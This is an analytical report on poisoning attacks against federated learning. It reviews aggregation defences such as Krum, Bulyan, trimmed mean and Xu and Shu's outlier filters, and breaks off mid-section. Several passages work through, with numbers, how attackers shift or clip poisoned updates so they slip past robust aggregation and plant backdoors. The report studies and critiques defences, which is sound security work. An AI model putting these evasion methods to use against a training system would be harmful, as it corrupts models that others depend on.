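# Why defences against model poisoning fail when the attack is not the one they assumed

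## Distributed training and poisoned updates

Federated learning lets many owners of data train one machine-learning model together without handing the data over. Each participant, called a client (some papers write "worker"), trains on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model, called an update, to a central server that coordinates the work. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for improving a keyboard or a photo app, but much of it is private. Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank have since adopted the method. Federated learning is one form of distributed learning, in which several machines share the work of training. More commonly, the machines sit in one data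 centre and can all read the same data.

Because the server has no access to the clients' data, it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. Anyone who controls a client can send a false update. Most defences target a few particular attacks, but the operator of a real system does not know beforehand which attack will come.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps. The server selects some of the clients that are available; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi. The server sends them the model's current parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each client computes an update, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the direction and size of the proposed change. The server combines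 the updates into a single one by an aggregation rule, normally an average. Finally it applies the result to the model, and the next round begins. In symbols,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η · F(u₁, …, uₙ),

where θ(t) stands for the parameters in round t, uᵢ for the update from client i, F for the aggregation rule and η for the server's step size. Most defences do their work just before F or inside it, as Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, found when they classified the existing ones.

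Clients compute their updates in one of two ways. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), a client sends a single gradient, the direction in which the model's error on the client's data changes fastest. In FedAvg (federated averaging), the client takes many small training steps and sends the resulting change in the model. FedAvg needs far fewer rounds. When McMahan and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits at 99% accuracy, with the data shuffled evenly over the clients, FedSGD took 626 rounds and the best setting of FedAvg took 18. Each client in that setting made 1,200 local steps per round. Because of these local steps, a FedAvg update reflects one client's peculiarities more than a single gradient does, which makes it harder for a server to tell an unusual honest update from a poisoned one.

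Deployments also differ in scale. In cross-silo learning, the clients are institutions such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100, and nearly all take part in every round, so an attacker who controls one hospital out of ten supplies about a tenth of the updates each time. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, up to ten billion in Avent and colleagues' table of typical scales. The server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and most devices help train a given model at most once, so an attacker who controls one phone may never be sampled.

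### Why a plain average fails

Suppose four clients train a model with two parameters. Three honest clients send the updates (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2), whose average is (1, 2). The fourth client, an attacker, sends (−7, −14). The average of all four is then (−1, −2), which has the same length as the honest average but points in the opposite direction. The attacker chose this result in advance and calculated its update by multiplying the desired average by four and subtracting the sum of the honest updates.

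Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that, in general, one client can make a weighted average equal any vector it chooses, provided every weight is non-zero. They call such a client Byzantine, a term from the study of unreliable computer networks for a participant that may send anything at all. They also assume that Byzantine clients can see every honest update and coordinate with one another. An attacker needs to see the honest updates to hit an exact target, but not to do damage. If the fourth client knows nothing about the others and sends (−700, −1400), the average becomes (−174.25, −348.5), which still ruins the model.

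A server could instead take the median of each entry. In the first example that gives (0.9, 1.9), close to the honest answer. The median works here because the three honest updates nearly agree and the false one is far from them. Federated learning does not guarantee either condition.

The proof assumes that the attacker is present whenever the server averages, which is often untrue in a large deployment. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, pointed out that work on attacks and defences commonly assumed an attacker who held a quarter or even half of the clients. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, a quarter would mean 250 million phones. When they simulated plain averaging with only 0.01% of clients sending corrupted updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST,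 a set of handwritten characters. They concluded that averaging is highly robust in practice. That is generous given that one client in ten thousand caused a ten-point loss on FEMNIST, but training did not collapse as the proof might lead one to expect. Sampling probably explains much of this. At a share of 0.01%, a server that samples 50 clients per round includes a compromised one about once in 200 rounds, and a server that samples 5,000 includes one in about two rounds out of five. In the rounds between, honest updates can repair some of the damage.

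Small federations lack this protection. For them, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued instead that an attacker would seldom gain control of a client, because banks and hospitals are bound by contract and have professionals maintaining their software.

### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can corrupt an update directly or through the client's training data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and sends whatever vector it chooses. In data poisoning, it alters only the training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client then trains normally. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "model poisoning" more broadly, for any attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. Its definition also covers a supplier who plants malicious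 code in a model. Here the term means a deliberately corrupted update.

Avent and colleagues note that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because poisoned data always reach the server as an altered update. A defence that withstood every corrupted update would therefore withstand corrupted data too. They conjecture that a defence against corrupted data would not always withstand corrupted updates, because an attacker who can write the update directly need not find data that would produce it. Simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues are consistent with this. On FEMNIST, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy by two points, while model poisoning by 0.01% reduced it by ten. However, far more people are able to poison data, for example by mislabelling their own photographs, than to rewrite an app.

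Attacks also differ in purpose. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, while a backdoor makes the model err only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger or feature. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird"; the trained model then calls any green car with that mark a bird. In a semantic backdoor, the feature occurs naturally, so nobody needs to tamper with the input later. The attacker might make the model misread all green cars, or all cars photographed against a striped background.

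An untargeted attack lowers a model's accuracy, but a successful backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so an operator who watches only accuracy will miss it. Researchers therefore report a backdoor's attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model gets wrong in the way the attacker wanted. Many papers use "targeted attack" to mean either a backdoor or an attack that causes errors on a few specific inputs or one class. Backdoors and untargeted attacks can also overlap, because a backdoor triggered by a feature that every input has is an untargeted attack.

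### The parts of an attack model

An attack model describes the attacker that a defence's designers have in mind. Shejwalkar and colleagues divide it into the attacker's objective, knowledge and capability, and Vassilev and colleagues use much the same categories. It helps to list the method separately when considering unforeseen attacks, because two attackers with the same aim, information and resources can still send very different updates. Khan and colleagues give an unusually full description of the attacker in their experiments, which makes that attacker a convenient example.

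| Part | What it settles | The attacker in Khan and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which errors the attacker wants | Lower accuracy on all test inputs |
| Knowledge | What the attacker can see | The global model, the aggregation rule and, in most runs, the honest clients' updates |
| Power | How many clients it controls, and what it can change on them | 20% of clients by default, with full control over their updates |
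| Method | How it computes the false update | Start from the average honest update and push in a harmful direction |

An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, meaning everything about the system, to black-box, meaning almost nothing. Federated learning pushes attackers towards the white-box end because the server sends the model to every client it selects. The aggregation rule and the other clients' updates may stay hidden. An attack is adaptive if the attacker knows the defence and designs the update to get past it. In one of the two methods that Khan and colleagues used, the attacker searches for the largest harmful change that the aggregation rule will still let through.

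The Byzantine client is an attack model that leaves most of these four parts unrestricted. The client may pursue any goal by any method, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it has full knowledge. The model limits only the attacker's power, by capping the number of such clients.

### Heterogeneous data and two kinds of assumption

Clients' data usually differ. One person texts in Welsh and another in slang, and a children's hospital sees different patients from a cancer clinic. Such data are called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID case as one where the model's error on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to its error on everyone's data. To test an extreme case, they sorted 60,000 handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients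 held examples of only two digits. With the same settings, FedAvg needed 173 rounds on these data, compared with 18 on shuffled data.

Honest updates can differ widely from one another, which makes poisoned updates harder to detect. A client that has trained only on fours and sevens will send an update that looks abnormal next to one from a client with ones and eights, even though both clients are honest.

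Krum, the aggregation rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the rest. The proof that Krum works assumes a limit on the attacker's power. If n clients report and f of them are Byzantine, it requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most eight Byzantine clients out of 20.

The proof also requires honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, and their typical distance from it to be small compared with the gradient's length. This assumption about the honest clients is needed however the attacker behaves. Under Blanchard and colleagues' formula, the honest clients must agree more closely as the guarantee covers more attackers. With 20 clients, the typical distance must stay below about a tenth of the gradient's length if four are Byzantine, and below about one twenty-eighth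 if eight are.

An attacker can break the first assumption by acquiring more clients than the designers allowed for. The second can fail without an attacker, when clients' data differ. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and heterogeneous data, and found 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging against 46.9% for Krum. Some of that loss comes from Krum using only one client's update per round, since a variant that averages many selected updates reached 86.2%. But a single update would represent the others much better if the clients' data were alike. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that clients can reduce the spread by computing each gradient on more examples, but this reduces only random noise, not the real differences between clients' data.

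An operator can partly test assumptions about honest clients before launch by simulating training on similar data, but a simulation cannot show how many clients an attacker will control or what the attacker will want. The two kinds of assumption also interact during training. When honest updates vary widely, a false update can do more harm without standing out. A defence that assumes nothing about the attacker's method may therefore still depend heavily on how similar the honest clients are.

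### The term zero-day

The term "zero-day" comes from software piracy, where it first referred to the number of days since a program's public release. Zero-day software was software that hackers had taken from a developer's computer before it came out. People later used the term for the security holes that made such thefts possible, and for the number of days the maker had had to fix them. Today a zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the people able to fix it do not know about, and a zero-day attack exploits it while no patch exists.

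*Attack-model-agnostic defense against model poisonings in distributed learning* (Xu and Shu, 2024) extends the term "zero-day attack" to learning systems that are deployed before anyone knows which attack they will face. The term fits because a defence at deployment reflects only the attacks its designers thought of. In this setting, a zero-day attack is a poisoning attack of a kind they did not anticipate, and it need not be new or secret. For example, a backdoor method published years earlier is a zero-day attack on a server whose defence checks only for falling accuracy.

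The comparison with software zero-days fits less well in other ways. A zero-day usually lies in a specific mistake in the code, and a patch can close it for good. Federated learning is vulnerable because, by design, it accepts updates that nobody can verify. A new aggregation rule also does not undo earlier harm, because the poisoned updates have already changed the model's parameters and every client selected since then has trained from them.

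## The zero-day argument and the experiment behind it

Xu and Shu argue that a defence designed for one attack often does poorly against others. A filter that looks for backdoors, for example, may not stop an attacker who only wants to keep the model from learning. An operator cannot know at launch which attack will come, so Xu and Shu want a first line of defence that relies on as few assumptions about the attack as possible. They call such a defence attack-model-agnostic.

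Xu and Shu reject the alternative of installing many specialised defences at once, much as antivirus software guards against many known viruses, because defences against different attacks are "typically not compatible with each other". They give no experiment or example to support this claim.

Later the same year, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, showed that defences can be combined. In one version, the server runs every available defence in each round, tests the resulting models on 100 held-out examples and keeps the best. The other needs no held-out data, because the server passes the outputs of several defences to a final one that combines them. In simulations with 30 clients and heterogeneous data, no single defence was best against every attack. Averaged over the attacks, both combinations kept the loss of accuracy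 well below ten points, even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the combinations took about 1.3 and 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.25 to 0.41 seconds for the single defences that Yue and colleagues timed.

The incompatibility claim is partly true. The simplest combination would accept only the updates that every defence accepts, and Yue and colleagues left it out because the defences often disagreed and might together reject every client. A bigger problem is that a stack can contain only defences that somebody has already written. Yue and colleagues also designed an attack against their own combinations, which searches for an inaccurate model close to the expected next one and steers the server towards it. On two of their three datasets, it reduced accuracy by up to 5 to 15 points more than the best existing attacks did. So an operator can stack defences, but stacking does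 not remove the zero-day problem.

### A general form for poisoned updates

To build a defence that does not depend on the attack, Xu and Shu look for something that all poisoned updates share. They write the poisoned update g̃ as the client's true update g plus an attack vector ε:

g̃ = g + ε.

The attacker may also drop g and send ε alone. Xu and Shu then rewrite the poisoned update as a mixture,

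g̃ = ρ · g + (1 − ρ) · ε, with 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,

and call ρ the heritage factor. The name comes from an analogy with inheritance: each client leaves what it has learned to the global model, and the other clients inherit it when they download the model for the next round. An honest client has ρ = 1, and a client that sends nothing but the attack vector has ρ = 0. In their experiments, the honest clients' accuracy rose with ρ, and at ρ = 0 training did not converge. They add that an honest client might choose a value below 1 to protect its privacy, because an exact update can leak training data.

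However, the heritage factor is a poor measure of an attack. Any ρ below 1 can produce the same poisoned update with a suitable choice of ε, so an update has no single heritage factor. The value also doesn't show how harmful the update is. With ρ = 0.9 and ε = −100g, the client sends −9.1g, which is a strong attack, while with ρ = 0 and ε = g it sends an honest update. None of the defences in the paper uses the heritage factor, and they depend instead on the size of the attack vector.

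### Four attacks on an undefended server

Xu and Shu simulated a server with 20 or 30 clients on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They divided the images randomly among the clients, so the clients had similar data. Each client trained for one full pass over its data in every round, and each reported result is an average of 50 runs. In the basic experiment, one malicious client scaled its attack to various multiples of a true update.

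| Attack | How the attacker makes its update | Scale at which training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Draws random numbers from a normal distribution based on its own first update | Above about 900 |
| Gradient ascent | Trains a copy of the global model to increase its error | Above about 900 |
| Label flipping | Trains on data with one class relabelled, for example sevens as ones | Above about 75 |
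| Backdoor | Trains on images with a patch in the bottom right corner and a false label | Above about 30 |

At the same scale, gradient ascent did more damage than random noise, as expected of an attack that pushes in a harmful direction. When Xu and Shu split a fixed total scale among 20%, 33% or just under half of the clients attacking together, more attackers did more harm. They had reported the opposite in a shorter 2022 version of the paper, where a single large update did more harm than the same total split among several clients. In that version the server applied the clients' updates one after another instead of combining them, so the benefit of splitting an attack may depend on how the server handles updates.

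From these runs, Xu and Shu concluded that size is the dominant factor in whether an attack succeeds, whatever its type. They found that a successful attack vector is typically at least ten times as large as a true update.

The thresholds depend on the set-up. According to the paper's formula, the server adds up the updates and multiplies the sum by 0.01, so each update has a weight of 1%. In a plain average over 20 clients, each would have a weight of 5%, and an attacker could move the model equally far with a fifth of the scale. The thresholds also show only where these particular attacks made training fail, and an attacker can do damage at smaller scales. If 19 honest clients send the same update u, a twentieth can cancel their updates by sending −19u and reverse them by sending −39u. Both are large compared with an honest update, but far below 900.

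### Five general defences and a specialised one

If every successful attack is large, poisoned updates will be outliers, and a server can look for outliers without knowing which attack produced them. Xu and Shu tested five defences of this kind, two of their own and three adapted from earlier work.

With **DropOne**, the server leaves out each client in turn and computes the standard deviation of the remaining updates. It then removes the client whose absence gives the smallest value. In the earlier example with four clients, the first entries of the updates were 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −7. The standard deviation is 0.16 without the attacker and 3.7 or 3.8 without any one of the honest clients. The server can repeat the procedure if it suspects several attackers, but each pass removes a client even when all of them are honest.

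Xu and Shu test a rule they call Krum, which removes updates that lie more than a threshold number of standard deviations from the mean of all updates. The original Krum compares each update with its nearest neighbours and does not use the mean, so the results give little evidence about it. Xu and Shu chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy in their experiments, which an operator who has not yet seen the attack cannot do.

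The choice matters because the right threshold depends on the number of attackers. Suppose that m of 20 clients all send the same huge vector while the honest updates lie close together. The attackers then lie √((20 − m)/m) standard deviations from the mean, however large their vector is, because a larger vector also increases the standard deviation. That distance is 4.4 standard deviations for one attacker and 2 for four, so a threshold of three would catch a lone attacker but miss a group of four. With nine attackers, the distance falls to 1.1, and the honest clients are almost as far from the mean, at 0.9.

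**AFA (adaptive federated averaging)** compares the directions of updates rather than their sizes. Xu and Shu compute the cosine similarity between each update and the mean. This score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A large poisoned update pulls the mean towards itself, so the low scores can belong to honest clients. In the four-client example the mean is (−1, −2), so the attacker scores 1 and the honest clients score about −1. A server that removed the low scores would keep only the attacker. Xu and Shu recognise this problem and suggest that the server can still identify the attacker because its score differs from the others.

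*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019), which introduced AFA, describes a more precise rule. The server compares the mean of the scores with the median. If the mean is lower, it looks for attackers among the low scores, and otherwise among the high ones. In the example, the mean score is about −0.5 and the median about −0.99, so the server looks among the high scores and finds the attacker. It repeats the check until it finds no more outliers, and it eventually stops selecting clients that keep sending bad updates. The method assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Xu and Shu describe neither the median check nor the blocking of clients, so their results may understate what AFA can do.

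**SSIM (structural similarity).** Xu and Shu borrow this measure of how alike two pictures look from image processing. The server keeps each client's updates from the current round and several earlier ones, and treats each series as a picture. It picks some clients at random as references, compares every client's series with each reference, and removes the clients that are dissimilar to a majority of the references. This is the only one of the five that uses past rounds. It would be hard to apply to a large network of phones, where most devices take part at most once and leave no series to compare.

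Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces long vectors to a few numbers that capture most of the differences between them. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) used it against label flipping and could clearly separate malicious from honest updates when 2% to 20% of the clients were malicious. In Xu and Shu's version, for each output label, the server takes the part of each update that affects that label, reduces it by PCA, sorts the clients into two clusters and discards one cluster as malicious. Xu and Shu argue that the method works against other attacks too, because a difference in size will also show up in the components. They do not explain how the server knows which cluster to discard, and because it always makes two clusters, it will discard one even when nobody is attacking.

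For comparison, Xu and Shu included one defence designed for a specific attack. *CRFL* (certifiably robust federated learning; Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) aims to give a mathematical guarantee against backdoors. After each round, the server combines the updates, shrinks the global model's parameters if their overall size exceeds a limit, and adds random noise before sending the model out. After training, it makes many copies of the model (1,000 in the experiments), adds fresh noise to each, and has them vote on every input. If the vote is clear enough, the server can calculate a certified radius. If the attacker's changes to its training examples were smaller than this radius, the prediction would have been the same without the backdoor.

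The radius shrinks as the attack gets stronger. Other things being equal, it is proportional to

σ / (R · γ · q),

where σ is the amount of noise in the attacked round, R the number of attackers, γ the factor by which they scale up their updates and q the share of their training examples that they poison. An attacker who scales an update by 30 thus divides the radius by 30. The proof also assumes that all attackers strike in the same single round and train honestly afterwards, and that the model's error is a convex function of its parameters, roughly a single bowl with no separate valleys. Neural networks do not satisfy that condition, and Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on a simpler model, logistic regression.

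### Results with the defences in place

Xu and Shu report that all five general defences worked against all four attacks when there was one attacker. Krum (in their version), SSIM and PCA clustering restored accuracy to its level without an attacker, while AFA and DropOne did less well. On CIFAR-10, they used a single attacker among 20 clients and varied only its scale. They regarded the other settings as special cases of this one and tested them only on MNIST.

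At fixed scales of 900 and 1,500, AFA and DropOne got worse as the number of honest clients grew. Xu and Shu attribute this to one very large update pulling the mean and standard deviation towards itself, so that the server removes honest clients instead. This is plausible for AFA, as the four-client example shows, but less so for DropOne. Leaving out the client furthest from the mean always reduces the total spread the most, and a lone outlier among 20 clients pulls the mean only a twentieth of the way towards itself, so it remains the furthest. The server might still remove honest clients if it repeated the procedure after removing the attacker, but Xu and Shu do not report how often they repeated it.

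The defences did worse against several attackers working together. AFA failed against random noise in most of these runs, perhaps because its angle-based test works poorly when attack vectors point in many random directions. SSIM weakened when almost half of the clients were malicious, because almost half of its references were then malicious too. If the server drew three references from 20 clients, at least two would be malicious about 9% of the time with four attackers and 42% of the time with nine.

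Xu and Shu found that CRFL stopped only one type of backdoor, taken from earlier work, and failed when they changed the trigger to a patch in the corner of the image. They take this as evidence that a defence built for one attack cannot cope with others. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they tested CRFL on neural networks with heavily scaled updates, well outside the conditions of its proof. CRFL is also the only specialised defence in the comparison. Its performance depends on the amount of noise, which Xu and Shu do not report. Too little noise lets a backdoor through, and too much makes the model inaccurate. In an experiment in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), the noise that stopped a newer backdoor in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by nearly half. That finding supports Xu and Shu's doubts about CRFL better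 than their own test does.

### Large size as a presumed attack model

The five defences can be used without knowing whether the attacker wants a backdoor or a useless model, but their designers do assume that the attacker sends updates much larger than, or otherwise far from, the honest ones. That assumption is also an attack model. Yue and colleagues make the same objection to earlier defences that check the length of an update. They argue that even if the designers claim to know nothing about the attack, the check works only if the attacker changes the length. Xu and Shu nearly concede the point in their conclusion, where they expect their defences to stop most future attacks "that take the approach of injecting a large-scale poisoning local updates".

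The experiment cannot show that attackers must send large updates. Xu and Shu strengthened four simple attacks by scaling them up, so it is no surprise that size decided the outcome. None of the four was designed to do harm while staying small. Xu and Shu cite research on attacks that keep each false update within the normal spread of the honest ones, but do not run any of them.

In the 2022 version, Xu and Shu noted that some defences did worse against small attack vectors and called this "innocuous", since vectors of that size did no visible damage. They had shown this only for attacks that weaken as their vectors shrink. They also acknowledged that a server cannot tell a slightly unusual poisoned update from an honest update by a client with different data.

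Another paper by Xu and Shu (2024), *Defending against model poisoning attack in federated learning*, published in the same volume of the same journal, provides similar evidence. It proposes a defence called MinVar, which gives suspicious updates less weight instead of removing them. Xu and Shu tested it with an attack in which colluding clients calculate the mean and standard deviation of their own honest updates and send the mean plus a few standard deviations. MinVar did less well when the shift was one or two standard deviations than when it was four to nine, especially when nearly half of the clients were malicious. They did not test DropOne or SSIM against this attack, so how those would fare is unknown.

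Another problem is that Xu and Shu judged all four attacks by the model's overall accuracy, which a good backdoor barely changes. The scale of 30 in their table is therefore the point at which the backdoor began to wreck the whole model, and a smaller scale might have planted the trigger without showing in the results. For the same reason, a return to normal accuracy does not show that a defence removed the backdoor. To measure the backdoor itself, they would have needed to report the attack success rate.

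Label flipping has the same weakness, and overall accuracy can hide much of its effect. In the paper that introduced the PCA defence, Tolpegin and colleagues had malicious clients relabel dogs as cats in CIFAR-10 and then train normally, without scaling their updates. When 20% of the 50 clients did this, the share of dogs that the model recognised fell by 25 percentage points. When 40% did, the model recognised no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. These results show that an attack can succeed without large updates. They involved many attackers, so they do not contradict the threshold of 75 for the lone attacker in Xu and Shu's basic experiment.

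Finally, Xu and Shu split their training data evenly among clients, which favours any defence that looks for outliers. In the MinVar paper, they list their own 2022 work on agnostic defences among the methods that treat false updates as outliers. They write that these methods perform poorly when clients' data differ or when several attackers collude, because an honest update may then be an outlier and a false one may not.

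## Poisoned updates that look like honest ones

Xu and Shu's defences look for updates that lie far from the rest, but no theorem supports them. Older aggregation rules based on the same idea do have supporting theorems, and the proof for the best known, Krum, holds even when malicious clients can send any vector. From 2018 onwards, researchers still defeated these rules with false updates that lay no further from the average than honest ones.

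### Rules that discard outliers

Krum gives every update a score that measures how far it lies from its nearest neighbours. If n clients report and the server allows for f malicious ones, the score of client i is

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ, and ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two updates. The server applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the others. Take the four clients from the first example in this report and add a fifth, honest one that sends (1.1, 2.1). With f = 1, each score adds up the squared distances to two neighbours. The honest clients score between 0.10 and 0.18 and the attacker scores about 637, so the server applies (1.0, 2.0), the update with a score of 0.10.

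The score leaves out distant updates because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, two attackers could otherwise beat it together. One would send a huge vector that drags the average of all the updates far away, and the other would send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to the rest.

Krum uses only one update per round, which slows training even without an attack. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) puts the slowdown at up to n-fold compared with averaging. Multi-Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues call m-Krum, discards fewer updates. The server selects one update with Krum, sets it aside, repeats this on the remaining updates until it has m, and averages those.

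The coordinate-wise median from the first example and the trimmed mean both treat each entry of the update separately. For each entry, the trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values, at least as many at each end as there are malicious clients, and averages the rest. For the five updates above, the median is (1.0, 2.0), and trimming one value at each end gives about (0.97, 1.97).

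Bulyan combines both approaches. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) designed it after finding a weakness in Krum, which they describe in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*. The distance between two updates does not show whether they differ slightly in every entry or enormously in one. If honest updates differ by about σ in each of d entries, the distance between them is of the order of √d · σ, which is 1,000σ for a model with a million parameters. An attacker can copy the average honest update and change a single entry by nearly that much. El Mhamdi and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 27 malicious clients out of 57. They attacked for only the first 50 rounds, but the model that Krum produced was still useless 950 rounds later.

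In Bulyan, the server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each entry, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median, so a single extreme value in one entry no longer gets through. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, which allows at most 11 malicious clients out of 50, while Krum allows 23. With 9 malicious clients out of 39, Bulyan matched the accuracy of a plain average over only the honest clients.

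El Mhamdi and colleagues also proved that each entry of Bulyan's result lies, on average, within the order of σ/√d of any honest client's value. Here σ is the deviation of the whole update, which grows with √d as the model gets larger, so the limit stays at roughly one honest standard deviation per entry. This rules out a large change to one parameter but allows a modest change to all of them at once.

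### What Krum's proof needs

A malicious update can win under Krum only if it scores at least as well as every honest one. Blanchard and colleagues use this to bound the distance between the winner and the true gradient by the distances among honest updates, whatever the attackers send. The bound is useful only if it is smaller than the gradient itself, because otherwise the winner could point the wrong way. The proof therefore requires

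η · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where σ is from here on the standard deviation of honest updates in a single entry, √d · σ is the typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient g, and

η = √( 2 · ( n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

For 50 clients, 12 of them malicious, η is about 23.6, so the honest updates must lie within about a twenty-fourth of the gradient's length from the true gradient. Their deviation falls only with the square root of the number of examples used to compute each update. If the deviation starts out as large as the gradient, each client needs about 556 times as many examples to meet this limit.

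The condition also gets harder to meet as training goes on. The gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a good solution, but the differences between clients need not shrink with it. Blanchard and colleagues note that once the gradient falls below η · √d · σ, malicious clients can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice, so they prove only that training reaches a region where the error surface is "almost flat". Related rules share this weakness because they commonly require the variance between honest gradients to stay below some factor of the gradients' average length, according to *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020).

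### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, based an attack on the spread of honest updates. The malicious clients estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for every entry, and all send the same update, with μ + zσ in each entry. The attackers choose z, the size of the shift in standard deviations. They can estimate μ and σ from the updates their own clients would honestly have sent, so they don't need to see anyone else's.

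Suppose again that 12 of 50 clients are malicious. To control the median of an entry, the attackers need 26 of the 50 values at or beyond their own. They supply 12 themselves, so 14 of the 38 honest values must happen to lie further out, and the other 24 must lie on the near side. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the shift must satisfy

Φ(z) = 24/38 ≈ 0.63,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. This gives z ≈ 0.34. Sorted by size, the values for a typical entry are now 24 honest ones, 12 false ones and 14 honest ones. The 25th and 26th values set the median, and both are false.

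The trimmed mean does a little better. After dropping 12 values at each end, the server averages 14 honest values and all 12 false ones. The result is on average about 0.16σ too high, compared with 0.08σ for a plain average over the 50 clients.

Krum compares whole updates by distance. In a model with a million independent entries of equal spread σ, an honest update differs from the mean by about σ in every entry, so it lies about √1,000,000 · σ = 1,000σ from the mean. The false update differs by 0.336σ in every entry and so lies only 336σ away. It is also closer to an honest update than two honest updates are to each other, because honest clients deviate in different directions and the false update hardly deviates at all. In units of a million σ², the squared distance is 2 between two honest updates, 1.11 between an honest and a false one, and 0 between two false ones. Krum adds up the 36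 smallest squared distances for each client and picks the update with the lowest total. A false update scores 11 × 0 + 25 × 1.11 ≈ 28, and an honest one scores 12 × 1.11 + 24 × 2 ≈ 61, so the server picks a false update. It would do so even if only one of the 12 attackers sent one.

The attackers in this example could use a much larger shift, up to about 1.4σ, and Krum would still select a false update, because the honest updates are so far from one another. This might not hold if a few directions accounted for most of the differences between clients, since some honest updates could then happen to lie closer to the mean than the false one. But the ratio of 336 to 1,000 would be the same even if some entries varied more than others, because the attackers scale the shift to the spread of each entry.

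Baruch and colleagues tested larger shifts than this on CIFAR-10, using a small network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When 20% of the 51 clients sent updates shifted by one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with a trimmed mean, but only 28% with a plain average, all relative to accuracy without an attack. With Krum, 5% of clients were enough for a loss of 33%. These results date from 2019 and come from small models and small images, but the ranking is what one would expect from the calculation. Krum does worst because it applies the false update in full, while averaging dilutes it among the honest ones.

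Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean, which it uses as its second stage, because its first stage can raise the proportion of false updates. With 51 clients, 12 of them attackers, the server first selects 27 updates. If Krum favours the false ones, all 12 are selected. The attackers then make up 44% of the selection instead of 24% of the clients, and a shift of about 1.1σ can still control the median.

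The attack also works for backdoors. The attackers train a model to respond to a trigger, such as a bright square in the corner of the image, and then clip every entry to within zσ of the honest mean. With z = 0.2, between 81% and 95% of triggered CIFAR-10 images got the attackers' label under the three robust rules, compared with 7% under plain averaging. But averaging is not safe in general. On MNIST, the attackers also planted the backdoor perfectly under plain averaging by using a larger shift and giving the backdoor more weight during training. Baruch and colleagues add that one malicious client could always send a huge update in case the server averages, while the others keep to small shifts in case it uses a robust rule.

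Sources disagree on how large a shift can pass unnoticed. The preprint of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), by Baruch and colleagues, divides by all 50 clients, including the malicious ones, which would give z ≈ 0.58 for this example. A reviewer corrected the formula in the reviews NeurIPS published, and later work such as *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, divides by the 38 honest clients, which gives z ≈ 0.34. The experiments in *A Little Is Enough* used shifts of 1 and 1.5, well above either figure, so they do not show that a shift of 0.34 does serious damage in practice. Another reviewer complained that the paper did not say whether the 12 malicious clients had seen the others' data. If they had, the experiments would not support the claim that the attack works without it.

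### Attacks that search for the most harmful update

The shift in *A Little Is Enough* is calculated from a formula that doesn't take into account which direction would hurt the model most. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead treat the choice of update as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attackers work out which way the global model would move without an attack, then look for updates that push the aggregate as far as possible in the opposite direction.

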